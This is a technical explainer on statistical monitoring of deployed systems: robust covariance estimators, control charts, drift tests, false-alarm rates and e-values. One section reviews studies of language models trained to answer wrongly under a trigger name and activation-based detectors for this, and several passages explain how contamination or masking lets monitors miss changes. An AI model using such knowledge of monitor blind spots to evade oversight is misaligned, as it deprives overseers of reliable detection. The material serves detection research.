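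If the only other assumption is a limit on the standard deviation of the clean data, a change of up to √(*ε*/2) times that limit can be undetectable. This is 0.22 times the limit with 10% contamination and 0.07 times with 1%. The change can be undetectable because the contamination can offset it, so that the observed data have the same distribution before and after. Any detector with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm will therefore, in some cases, have at least a 95% chance of never detecting the change.

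When a change is very large, the detection delay depends on how common contamination is, because the detector has to wait until a run of contaminated values is no longer a plausible explanation. Making the change even larger does not shorten the delay.

Tang and colleagues also propose a detector that nearly achieves the shortest possible delays. It compares the earliest observations with the most recent ones, using medians for short windows and a robust mean for long ones. The operator has to specify the contamination share, and the guarantee holds only if that share is below 9% and the observations are independent. More importantly, the guarantee covers only changes in the clean majority. A harmful change to 5% of requests counts as contamination in this model, so a detector can meet the guarantee and still miss it.

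### Changes of shape

A distribution can change shape without changing its median or MAD, just as it can without changing its mean or standard deviation. Suppose a score follows a normal distribution with a median of 0 and a MAD of 0.6745, and the system then changes so that half of the scores are exactly −0.6745 and half are exactly 0.6745. The median is still 0 if we follow the usual convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle scores. Every score lies 0.6745 from that median, so the MAD is also the same.

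The ordinary standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.67, but counting extreme scores would not detect the change, because no scores are extreme. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The normal distribution has 25% of its scores below −0.6745 and the new distribution has none, so the largest gap is 0.25. For 100 requests and a very large reference window, the usual limit at a false alarm rate of 5% is about 0.14, so the test detects the change.

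The table shows how different events in a window of 100 requests change four statistics. The mean and median columns give the expected change, measured in standard errors. The last column gives the gap between the underlying distributions or, for the single fault, the gap that the fault adds.

| Event | Mean | Median | Scores beyond 3.5 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of scores rise by 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.10 |
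| All scores rise by 0.5 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| One score is wrong by 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Scores split into two spikes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The single fault barely affects the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but the test will often miss the change to 10% of scores, because moving a tenth of the data can create a gap of at most 0.10 between the cumulative distributions. The test window must hold about 185 requests before the rejection threshold falls below 0.10.

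Maximum mean discrepancy can also miss changes that affect few requests. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) simulated data with ten features in which a shift occurred only where the first feature was below −3.5 or above 3.5. A test that learned which subgroup had changed was considerably more powerful than maximum mean discrepancy. However, it identified the subgroup with only 42% accuracy when the inputs had shifted and 74% when the outcomes had.

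## Monitoring many measurements at once

An operator who logs several measurements can give each one its own chart, but separate charts don't show how the measurements normally vary together. Suppose a chatbot's operator logs the length of each answer and the time the chatbot took to produce it. The operator takes logarithms and standardises both measurements, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because longer answers take more time to produce.

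Suppose we write each answer's length and response time as a pair, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. An answer at (2, 2) is long and slow. An answer at (2, −2) is just as long but unusually fast, perhaps because the service returned a stored text. Both answers are two standard deviations from the mean on the separate charts for length and response time, so neither triggers an alarm.

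### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlation into account. For a vector *x* of *d* measurements with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and covariances, its square is

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

The same number comes from finding *d* uncorrelated directions in the data, dividing the distance from the mean along each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, adding up the squares, and taking the square root. In the example, the directions are the two diagonals. The data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where both measurements rise together and 0.1 along the other. Both answers lie 2.83 from the centre, (2, 2) on the first diagonal and (2, −2) on the second, so their distances are 2.83/√1.9 = 2.05 and 2.83/√0.1 = 8.9.

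If the measurements jointly follow a normal distribution with known mean and covariance, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. With two measurements, 1% of ordinary observations have a *D*² above 9.21, a distance of 3.03. The fast answer far exceeds this limit and the slow one stays below it. If the measurements instead follow a heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom, about 3% of ordinary observations exceed the same limit.

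The limit must also be higher when the mean and covariance are estimated from a small sample. *Online robust covariance matrix estimation and outlier detection* (Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for clean normal data, *D*² exactly follows a scaled F distribution. With 50 reference observations of ten measurements, the correct 5% limit for *D*² is 26.0, compared with 18.3 for chi-squared. An operator who used 18.3 would flag about 19% of ordinary observations.

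Combining measurements can also hide a change in one of them. With 100 independent measurements, *D*² averages 100 and has a standard deviation of 14. If one measurement departs by three standard deviations, it adds about 9 to *D*², which is easy to miss, although that measurement's own chart would show it. An operator should therefore keep separate charts for the most important measurements.

### How outliers distort the covariance

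Masking is harder to notice with several measurements because faults can change the correlation while barely changing the spread of each measurement. Suppose 10% of the answers in the reference window are faulty and lie at (2, −2). The standard deviation of each measurement rises only from 1 to 1.12, but the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.36. The faulty answers' distance falls from 8.9 to 2.83, below the limit of 3.03, so the monitor flags none of them.

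### The minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw proposed in 1985, estimates the mean and covariance from only the *h* of *n* observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A smaller determinant means the observations are more tightly clustered. The determinant is 0.19 for the clean answers and 1.39 once the faults are included.

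Trying every subset is impossible, since there are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 75 observations out of 100. An algorithm called FAST-MCD therefore searches step by step:

1. Choose *h*, usually between half and three quarters of *n*.
2. Draw a few observations at random and compute their mean and covariance.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of all *n* observations from this estimate.
4. Keep the *h* closest observations and recompute the mean and covariance from them.
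5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the subset stops changing. No repetition can increase the determinant.
6. Start again from other random draws and keep the result with the smallest determinant.
7. Multiply the covariance by a correction factor, because the most central observations understate the spread.

In the example, one repetition is enough even if the search starts from all the data. The faults have a *D*² of 8.0, while 75% of all answers have a *D*² below about 2.4. The closest 75% therefore contain no faults, and the next estimate uses only clean answers.

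The MCD has its highest breakdown point when *h* is (*n* + *d* + 1)/2, rounded down. The breakdown point is then close to 50% when *n* is much larger than *d*, and 45% for 100 observations of ten measurements each. Setting *h* to three quarters of *n* lowers the breakdown point to about 25% but makes the estimate more precise on clean data.

The method needs more observations than dimensions. A subset of *h* observations can vary in at most *h* − 1 directions, so if *h* is no larger than *d*, every subset has a determinant of zero and the search cannot choose between them. In practice, an operator needs several times as many observations as dimensions.

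### The orthogonalised pairwise estimator

Another approach builds the covariance matrix from one-dimensional robust scales, such as the MAD or *Qₙ*. It relies on an identity that Gnanadesikan and Kettenring used in 1972:

cov(*X*, *Y*) = [var(*X* + *Y*) − var(*X* − *Y*)] / 4

For the clean answers, the sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference has a variance of 0.2, so their covariance is (3.8 − 0.2)/4 = 0.9. If we replace each variance with the square of a robust scale, we get a covariance that resists faults.

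But a matrix built pair by pair can contradict itself. Suppose the estimated correlation is 0.9 between *A* and *B*, 0.9 between *A* and *C*, and 0 between *B* and *C*. The variance of *B* + *C* − *A* would then be −0.6, which is impossible. The orthogonalised Gnanadesikan-Kettenring estimator (OGK), which Maronna and Zamar published in 2002, solves this problem as follows:

1. Divide each measurement by its robust scale.
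2. Compute the robust covariance of every pair.
3. Find the uncorrelated directions of the resulting matrix.
4. Project the data onto each direction and compute a robust scale there.
5. Rebuild the covariance matrix from these directions and scales, none of which can be negative.

When 10% of answers are at (2, −2) and the scaled MAD is used to measure spread, step 2 gives a correlation of only 0.50. The faulty answers increase the spread of the difference between the two measurements and, because their two values sum to zero, reduce the spread of the sum. After step 5 the correlation is 0.83, and the faulty answers have a distance of about 7.7, so the monitor flags them.

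OGK needs no random starts, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 100 measurements there are 4,950.

### Updating the covariance as data arrive

Both methods work on a complete data set, so a rolling baseline requires running them repeatedly. Guillot and colleagues propose an estimator that updates with each observation. It uses the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all observations, and the median covariation matrix, which is the matrix with the smallest total distance to the matrices (*x* − *m*)(*x* − *m*)ᵀ, where *x* is an observation and *m* is the centre. Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni developed the updating rule in *Fast Estimation of the Median Covariation Matrix* (2015) and found the method competitive with the MCD in low dimensions and with robust principal component methods in high dimensions.

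After an initial estimate from the first 100 observations, the software does the following for each new one:

1. Move the centre towards the observation by a step whose length does not depend on how far away the observation is, then average the result with past centres.
2. Update the median covariation matrix in the same way.
3. Find its uncorrelated directions and convert the spread in each into a variance, using simulated normal data.
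4. Compute *D*² and rescale it so that the running median of past values matches the chi-squared median.
5. Flag the observation if the rescaled *D*² exceeds the limit.

The method is robust because the length of each step doesn't depend on how far the observation is from the centre. If the step is 0.1, an observation one unit away moves the centre by 0.1, and so does one a thousand units away. The steps shrink over time so that the estimates settle.

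Step 3 is the slowest because its computation grows with the cube of *d*. A second version therefore processes observations in batches and finds the directions once per batch. With batches of size *d*, this version was about ten times as fast as the first.

Guillot and colleagues simulated 100 data sets for each setting, each with 10,000 observations of ten measurements, and replaced up to 40% or so of the observations with outliers. They used four scenarios:

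| Data | Shift of each mean, up or down | Standard deviations multiplied by | Correlation between neighbouring measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Scenario A | 4.29 | 402 | 0.92 |
| Scenario B | 2.72 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Scenario C | 1.92 | 6.3 | 0.79 |
| Scenario D | 0.86 | 2.0 | 0.61 |

In scenario A, both versions found every outlier when contamination was 30% or less. The ordinary covariance was already badly inflated at 5%. Above 35%, the robust versions began to miss outliers because the first 100 observations contained so many. In scenario D, even a detector given the true mean and covariance missed more than half of the outliers, so better estimation could not have helped much.

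The false positive rate did not match the intended 5%. Guillot and colleagues attribute this to an overestimated covariance, which the rescaling in step 4 failed to correct. In another simulation, where outliers differed from normal data only in their correlations, the rate was above 5%, though the new methods raised fewer false alarms than the MCD and OGK. The estimates also took 1,000 to 2,000 observations to settle, so early alarms are unreliable.

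On records from real servers, the new methods kept false positives under control on the three machines examined in detail. The MCD's false positive rate varied widely on two of these machines, and it missed many anomalies when it had difficulty finding a stable subset. OGK raised few false alarms but also missed many anomalies. The batch version was the fastest, taking less time in total for all the machines on which it finished than the MCD or OGK took for one.

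This comparison favours the new methods in one respect, because the MCD and OGK had to be recomputed from scratch as data arrived, while an operator with a fixed baseline computes the covariance only once. Guillot and colleagues also removed measurements with correlations above 0.7 before the test. This makes the covariance easier to estimate, but in the example of the fast answer it would remove one of the two measurements, and the test would miss the anomaly.

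### More dimensions than observations

Embeddings and activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, often have thousands of dimensions. Each layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B represents a word fragment by 4,096 numbers. With 1,000 reference prompts, the sample covariance has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions, so it has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

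The chi-squared limit can flag far too many ordinary observations even when there are somewhat more clean observations than dimensions. With 200 clean observations of 100 measurements, a new ordinary observation has an average *D*² of 204 instead of 100, and nearly all such observations exceed the 1% chi-squared limit of 136.

Dimension reduction keeps only some directions, typically the principal components along which the data vary most. This makes the covariance invertible and reduces computation, but anomalies in the discarded directions can no longer be detected. If the operator kept only the first principal component in the two-measurement example, the answer at (2, −2) would have a distance of 0, because its projection onto that component equals the mean.

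Shrinkage keeps every direction and replaces the sample covariance with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix, such as one without correlations. This makes all variances positive but also reduces the influence of real correlations. In the example, giving the simpler matrix a weight of 20% lowers the correlation to 0.72 and the distance of (2, −2) from 8.9 to 5.3. At 100%, both answers have a distance of 2.83, so the monitor can no longer distinguish them.

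Guillot and colleagues list shrinkage among the robust methods, but shrinkage alone offers little protection against outliers. An extreme observation can still move the sample covariance, and therefore the weighted average that shrinkage produces, by any amount. It is safer to shrink a robust covariance matrix, an option they also mention.

### Language models trained to answer wrongly

Researchers have used the Mahalanobis distance on activations to detect when a language model gives unreliable answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

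They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activations, which reduced thousands of dimensions to one number per layer. They then fitted a mean and covariance to these numbers for easy questions in Alice's context and scored hard questions by their Mahalanobis distance. This gave an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

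A detector could succeed at this test just by recognising that the prompt did not contain the name "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names absent from their reference data. Detection became harder or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition.

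They compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which measures whether an example lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. The table shows AUROC on activations, averaged over the layers tested. "Not learned" means the model had not learned to answer differently in the two contexts.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis | Llama 3.1 8B, local outlier factor | Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis | Mistral 7B, local outlier factor |
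|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Multiplication | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Modular addition | 0.87 | 1.00 | not learned | not learned |
| City populations | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Hemispheres | not learned | not learned | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | not learned | not learned | 0.55 | 0.52 |
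| Sentiment | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Science questions | not learned | not learned | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Both methods worked well on arithmetic but did little better than guessing on several other tasks. The science questions had the additional problem that even normal test examples differed from the reference, because over 99% of the easy reference questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard test questions had the answer "false".

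When Johnston and colleagues combined layers and averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. They write that they excluded tasks a model had not learned, but the Llama average matches the individual scores only if those tasks are included. Excluding them would raise the Llama average to 0.86, but would not remove Llama's low score on city populations, a task both models learned.

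Other methods gave these averages:

- A score that looks for directions in which a whole batch of test data varies more than the reference data reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. It needs the unlabelled test data in advance, so it cannot catch the first anomaly as it happens.
- Asking the question again in different words scored 0.51 for Mistral, no better than guessing.
- For Llama, a Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between features scored 0.73, almost as high as the full version. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features.

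Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Another kind of detector estimates how much altering parts of the model's internal computation would change its answer. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, this approach with the local outlier factor reached 0.96 for Mistral after combining layers, compared with 0.51 for activations. Simply joining the two sets of features did not improve the average result.

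It is unclear whether these detectors respond to wrong answers or only to the marked context. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where both roles would give the same answer (0.83) than on those where their answers differed (0.79). It also scored 0.88 on modular addition, even though Mistral had not learned to answer those problems differently for the two roles. A high score may therefore mean only that the prompt is unusual.

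Neither study tested robust covariance estimation. Both fitted the ordinary mean and covariance to trusted examples, which contained only the correct role. In deployment, the reference window may contain some of the behaviour the operator wants to detect. That behaviour could inflate the covariance and become harder to detect, as the fast answers did. There would often be too few observations to compute the MCD at full dimension, so an operator would first have to reduce the dimensions, for example by using one probe per layer.

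### Changes in how measurements combine

The Mahalanobis distance scores each observation separately, but a shift in the relationship between measurements can make every observation look ordinary. Suppose the correlation between answer length and response time rises from 0.9 to 0.99, while the distribution of each stays the same. The average *D*² against the old baseline falls from 2 to 1.15, so the monitor raises fewer alarms. If the correlation instead falls to 0, the average rises to 10.5 and the shift is easy to detect.

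A joint-distribution test compares all the measurements together between the test window and the reference window. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Hinder and colleagues in which Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on separate features did little better than chance when only the correlation between features changed. Kernel-based tests did not have this problem.

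Pullu and colleagues tested features together with a label in 20 artificial data streams of five types. In these streams, the rule linking features to labels changed while the distribution of features stayed the same. Kernel tests and tests that project the data onto random directions detected the change in all five types. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each column, corrected for multiple testing, missed it in two. The joint tests may have succeeded partly because of a change in how common each label was, which Pullu and colleagues did not test separately.

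They also used a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The table had no real outcomes, so they created a label from the similarity of product images. They then switched some rows, gradually or suddenly, to a label based on text similarity, leaving the features unchanged. They divided the table into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each block with a fixed reference.

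An exact kernel test compares every pair of rows, which is too slow at this scale. One alternative computes 200 random wave-shaped functions of each row, averages each function over each window, and adds up the squared differences between the windows' averages. Its computation time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Another alternative, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects the rows onto random directions and measures how far apart the windows' sorted values are.

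The table shows the results for the four strong scenarios, in which 5% to 10% of all labels changed, and the four weak ones, in which fewer than 0.6% changed.

| Test | Changed blocks detected, strong | False positives, strong | Changed blocks detected, weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test with random functions | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | about 10% | 10% to 17% |
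| Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sliced Wasserstein distance flagged unchanged blocks nearly as often as it detected the weak scenarios, so those detections mean little. The kernel test's low false positive rate is somewhat optimistic because Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using some of the unchanged blocks on which they measured that rate. They also ran each scenario only once.

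The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests flagged every block because of two columns of identification numbers. The reference and the blocks came from different parts of the table, so these columns differed by about 0.20 even without a shift, while the label differed by only about 0.06. Pullu and colleagues suggest removing such columns or sampling the reference and the blocks in the same way.

That gap of 0.06 means that the share of positive labels changed by about six percentage points, which a simple chart of that share could have detected in blocks of this size. The Trendyol results therefore show that a kernel test can run on very large tables, but not that it finds shifts that do not appear in any single column.

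## Thresholds and false alarms

A monitor's threshold determines how often an operator investigates a false alarm. We can calculate this rate by assuming that nothing has changed and that the readings are independent.

### The cost of a three-standard-deviation rule

For normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation, the rule has a false alarm rate of 0.27%. The average run length is the average number of checks up to and including the first alarm. If every check has the same probability *p* of a false alarm, this average is 1/*p*, or 370 checks here.

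An operator who checks one number a day therefore gets a false alarm about once a year. With 100 measurements checked every hour, there are 2,400 checks a day, and the operator gets

2,400 × 0.0027 = 6.5 false alarms a day

In any given hour, the probability that at least one of the 100 measurements triggers an alarm is 1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or 24%.

These figures rise quickly when the rule's assumptions fail. The table applies the same rule to heavy-tailed Laplace data and to a baseline whose spread is 10% too low.

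| Data and baseline | False alarm rate | Average run length | False alarms a day (2,400 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, baseline known | 0.27% | 370 | 6.5 |
| Normal, spread 10% too low | 0.69% | 144 | 17 |
| Laplace, true standard deviation | 1.4% | 70 | 34 |
| Laplace, scaled MAD | 4.6% | 22 | 110 |

The scaled MAD does worst because it underestimates the standard deviation of Laplace data.

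Raising the cut-off helps less than normal theory predicts when measurements have heavy tails. With 100 measurements checked hourly, a cut-off of four standard deviations gives about one false alarm a week if the measurements are normally distributed, but about 59 if they follow a Laplace distribution.

### When the baseline is an estimate

Estimates of the spread are often off by 10%. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial monitoring, simulates the usual recommendation of 25 reference samples of four or five readings each. The estimated spread is too low in half the simulations and too low by more than 10% in a tenth of them. The risk is greater with a scaled MAD, whose typical error from 100 clean, normally distributed readings is about 12%, compared with 7% for the ordinary standard deviation.

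The average run length can hide this problem. Suppose the estimated spread is 10% too low in half of monitors and 10% too high in the other half. The average run lengths of the two groups are 144 and 1,034, so the overall average is 589, which looks better than the intended 370. Yet the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 checks rises from 24% to 30%. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes this combination of a longer average and more early false alarms. It recommends also checking what proportion of possible reference samples would give an unacceptably short run length.

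In the simulations in *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025), which used reference samples of 30 to 8,000 observations, at least half of the charts had an average run length below the intended 370.4. The mean across all charts was close to 370.4 only with more than 5,000 observations.

One remedy is to widen the limits to allow for a poor estimate. The textbook chapter gives an example that resamples 100 reference readings to see how much the estimates vary. The example then raises the multiplier for one kind of chart from 2.938 to 3.384, which gives a 90% chance that the average run length is at least the intended 465.

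Wider limits delay detection of real changes and do not prevent every early false alarm. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) widens the limits of a chart for variances until the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 checks is 25%. Very early false alarms remain more likely when the reference sample is small. The paper recommends a reference sample of at least 100, based on how quickly the chart with wider limits detects real changes.

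### Setting the cut-off from held-out data

An operator can avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting the cut-off from held-out data, which are readings from normal operation that were not used to estimate the baseline. The software scores these readings against the baseline and uses one of the highest scores as the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is the largest of 369 held-out scores. If nothing has changed, a new score is equally likely to take any of the 370 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the cut-off with probability 1/370. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proves this property of ranks for independent observations from any single continuous distribution.

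Setting the cut-off from held-out scores corrects for heavy tails and for errors in the baseline. For example, if the estimated spread is 10% too low, the held-out scores and the new scores are inflated equally, and the cut-off rises to match.

However, the rate of 1/370 is an average over possible held-out samples. With any one sample of 369 scores, there is a 14% chance that the actual false alarm rate is more than twice that average. Using the tenth largest of 3,699 scores as the threshold keeps the same average and reduces that chance to 0.5%, but collecting that many hourly readings takes 154 days instead of 15.

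Faults in the held-out data cause the opposite error. If 1% of the 3,699 readings are extreme faults, the tenth largest score, which sets the cut-off, comes from a fault, and the monitor misses any change that scores lower. The operator still has to look for faults before setting the cut-off. The method also doesn't correct for the number of checks. At a false alarm rate of 1/370, 2,400 checks a day still produce about 6.5 false alarms.

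### Trading delay against false alarms

Engineers have used three kinds of control chart for decades, and each balances false alarms against detection delay differently. In the formulas below, *z* is the latest reading's distance from the baseline in standard deviations.

The Shewhart rule raises an alarm when *z* lies beyond ±3. It uses only the latest reading, so it detects large changes quickly but does not combine the evidence from a series of slightly high readings.

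The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up that evidence. It is Page's running total, the method that FOCuS extends, usually written in two parts, one for increases and one for decreases:

*C*⁺ ← max(0, *C*⁺ + *z* − *k*)

*C*⁻ ← max(0, *C*⁻ − *z* − *k*)

The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* is half the size of the shift that the operator wants to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013) shows in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* that this value comes from a likelihood ratio. For normally distributed data, the log-likelihood ratio of a reading *z* after a shift of *δ* versus before it is *δ*(*z* − *δ*/2). Dividing by *δ* gives *z* − *k*. The zero in the formula prevents a long period without a shift from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

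The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Roberts introduced in 1959, gives the newest reading a weight of *λ* and reduces the weight of older ones at each step:

*E* ← *λz* + (1 − *λ*)*E*

It starts at 0 and raises an alarm when *E* lies beyond

±*L* √(*λ*/(2 − *λ*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)²ⁱ])

after *i* readings. The square root is the standard deviation of *E*, and *L* determines the false alarm rate. With *λ* = 1, the EWMA becomes the Shewhart rule.

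The textbook chapter applies all three methods to simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5. The mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh reading. The next five values of *z* are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43, so the Shewhart rule raises no alarm. With *k* = 0.5, the upper CUSUM total climbs from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, and passes *h* = 5 at the fifth reading after the change. An EWMA with *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938 raises an alarm at the third reading after the change.

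The chapter also gives average run lengths for normal data with a known baseline. The top row shows the time to a false alarm, and the other rows show the time to detect a shift.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | EWMA, *λ* = 0.2 | EWMA, *λ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
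| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

CUSUM and EWMA detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart rule. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the Shewhart rule is at least as fast, so some operators run it alongside CUSUM.

Raising the threshold *h* of a CUSUM greatly reduces false alarms and delays detection only moderately. By a standard approximation, raising *h* from 5 to 8 lengthens the average time to a false alarm from about 470 checks to about 9,600, while the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10 checks to 16. For 100 measurements checked hourly, false alarms fall from about five a day to one every four days.

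A single faulty reading can trigger either chart. Starting from zero, the CUSUM alarms after one reading more than 5.5 standard deviations above the baseline, and the EWMA after one of about 4.9 once its limits have settled. After a fault of 10 standard deviations, the CUSUM stays above its threshold for nine readings, including the fault, even if the rest are exactly at the baseline. If *z* is capped at ±2 before it is added, as Huber's *ψ* would do, the CUSUM needs at least four high readings to go from zero to an alarm, so even a very large shift takes at least four readings to detect.

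An EWMA averages many readings, which makes it less sensitive to non-normal data but does not remove the effect of heavy tails. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, is 0 for normal data and 3 for Laplace data. An EWMA of Laplace data with *λ* = 0.2 has an excess kurtosis of 0.66, so its tails are still heavier than the formula for the control limits assumes. A smaller *λ* brings it closer to normal. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university notes, is therefore only partly right to describe the EWMA as generally insensitive to the assumption of normality.

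### Testing many features at once

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 measurements below 5% in each hourly round, each test gets a rate of 0.05%, which for normal data means a cut-off of about 3.5. The correction covers only one round, so 24 rounds still give about 1.2 false alarms a day.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms from five drift detectors on Adult Income, a public data set of about 30,000 personal records with 14 features. Each simulated day, the software drew a random batch of 50 to 500 records from the reference data and compared it with that data. Since nothing had changed, every alarm was false. Singh simulated 30 days for each batch size and repeated this with five random seeds.

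The detectors were the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy, least-squares density difference (which estimates the difference between two distributions directly) and adversarial validation (which trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones). The table shows the average number of days out of 30 with an alarm.

| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
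|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The PSI result arose because Singh used the customary threshold of 0.2 at every batch size. Random variation alone gives the index an average of roughly (bins − 1)/(batch size), which with Singh's 10 bins is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. Small batches therefore need a higher threshold.

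For 14 independent features and a batch of 100, this approximation predicts an alarm on about 7 days in 30, but Singh found alarms on 29. Rare categories that leave some bins almost empty may account for part of the gap.

The other results are harder to interpret. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the printed results for the three corrected detectors are the same with and without the correction. The stated corrected level of 0.007 is also wrong, since 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The printed detection rates cover only the uncorrected thresholds, so they do not support the claim that the correction made the tests less sensitive.

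The uncorrected tests also raised too few alarms. One test a day at the 5% level should give about 1.5 alarm days in 30, or about 15 if an alarm on any of 14 independent features counted. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test averaged 0.2 alarm days over the ten batch sizes. Singh does not explain how the 14 feature tests combine into one daily alarm. Ties in the categorical features make the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test less likely to raise an alarm, but maximum mean discrepancy, a single test of all features, also averaged only 0.2. These low figures are more plausible for a corrected threshold, so the paper may show the corrected results twice.

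The study is therefore good evidence that a fixed PSI threshold fails for small batches of these data, but it does not show how many false alarms the Bonferroni correction prevents.

### Repeated looks and e-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. If the operator fixes the sample size in advance and runs one test, raising an alarm when *p* is below 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If the operator tests a new batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, after 30 days and almost 100% after a year.

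Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm even when the operator pools the data. An operator who tests all the data so far after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, because each test is another chance for random variation to cross the limit. If the testing continues indefinitely, the chance approaches 100%.

An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. It can be understood as the payoff from a fair bet in which a gambler stakes all their capital, before each reading, on a change having occurred. Each reading multiplies the capital by its e-value, so several readings multiply the starting capital by the product of their e-values.

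If the gambler starts with 1 and nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the probability of reaching 20 were more than 1/20, those cases alone would bring the average capital above 1, which fair bets cannot do. If the operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/*α*, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most *α*, however often the operator looks.

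An operator may instead accept occasional false alarms and control only the average run length. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) use e-values to build versions of CUSUM that guarantee a minimum average run length without assuming a normal distribution. Their main example is the mean of a bounded variable, which covers confidence scores between 0 and 100.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, compare the two guarantees when the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. Their detector adds up the evidence for every possible start of the change and raises an alarm when the total reaches *A*, which ensures an average run length of at least *A*. The probability of a false alarm within the first *m* checks is at most *m*/*A*. With *A* = 1,000, for example, it is at most 10% in the first 100 checks.

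To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the detector has to give later start dates less and less weight. This adds a delay that grows roughly with the logarithm of the time before the change. The average delay also becomes infinite, because the detector always has some chance of never finding the change. Saha and Ramdas therefore give bounds on the delay that hold with high probability, instead of averages.

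### PITMonitor

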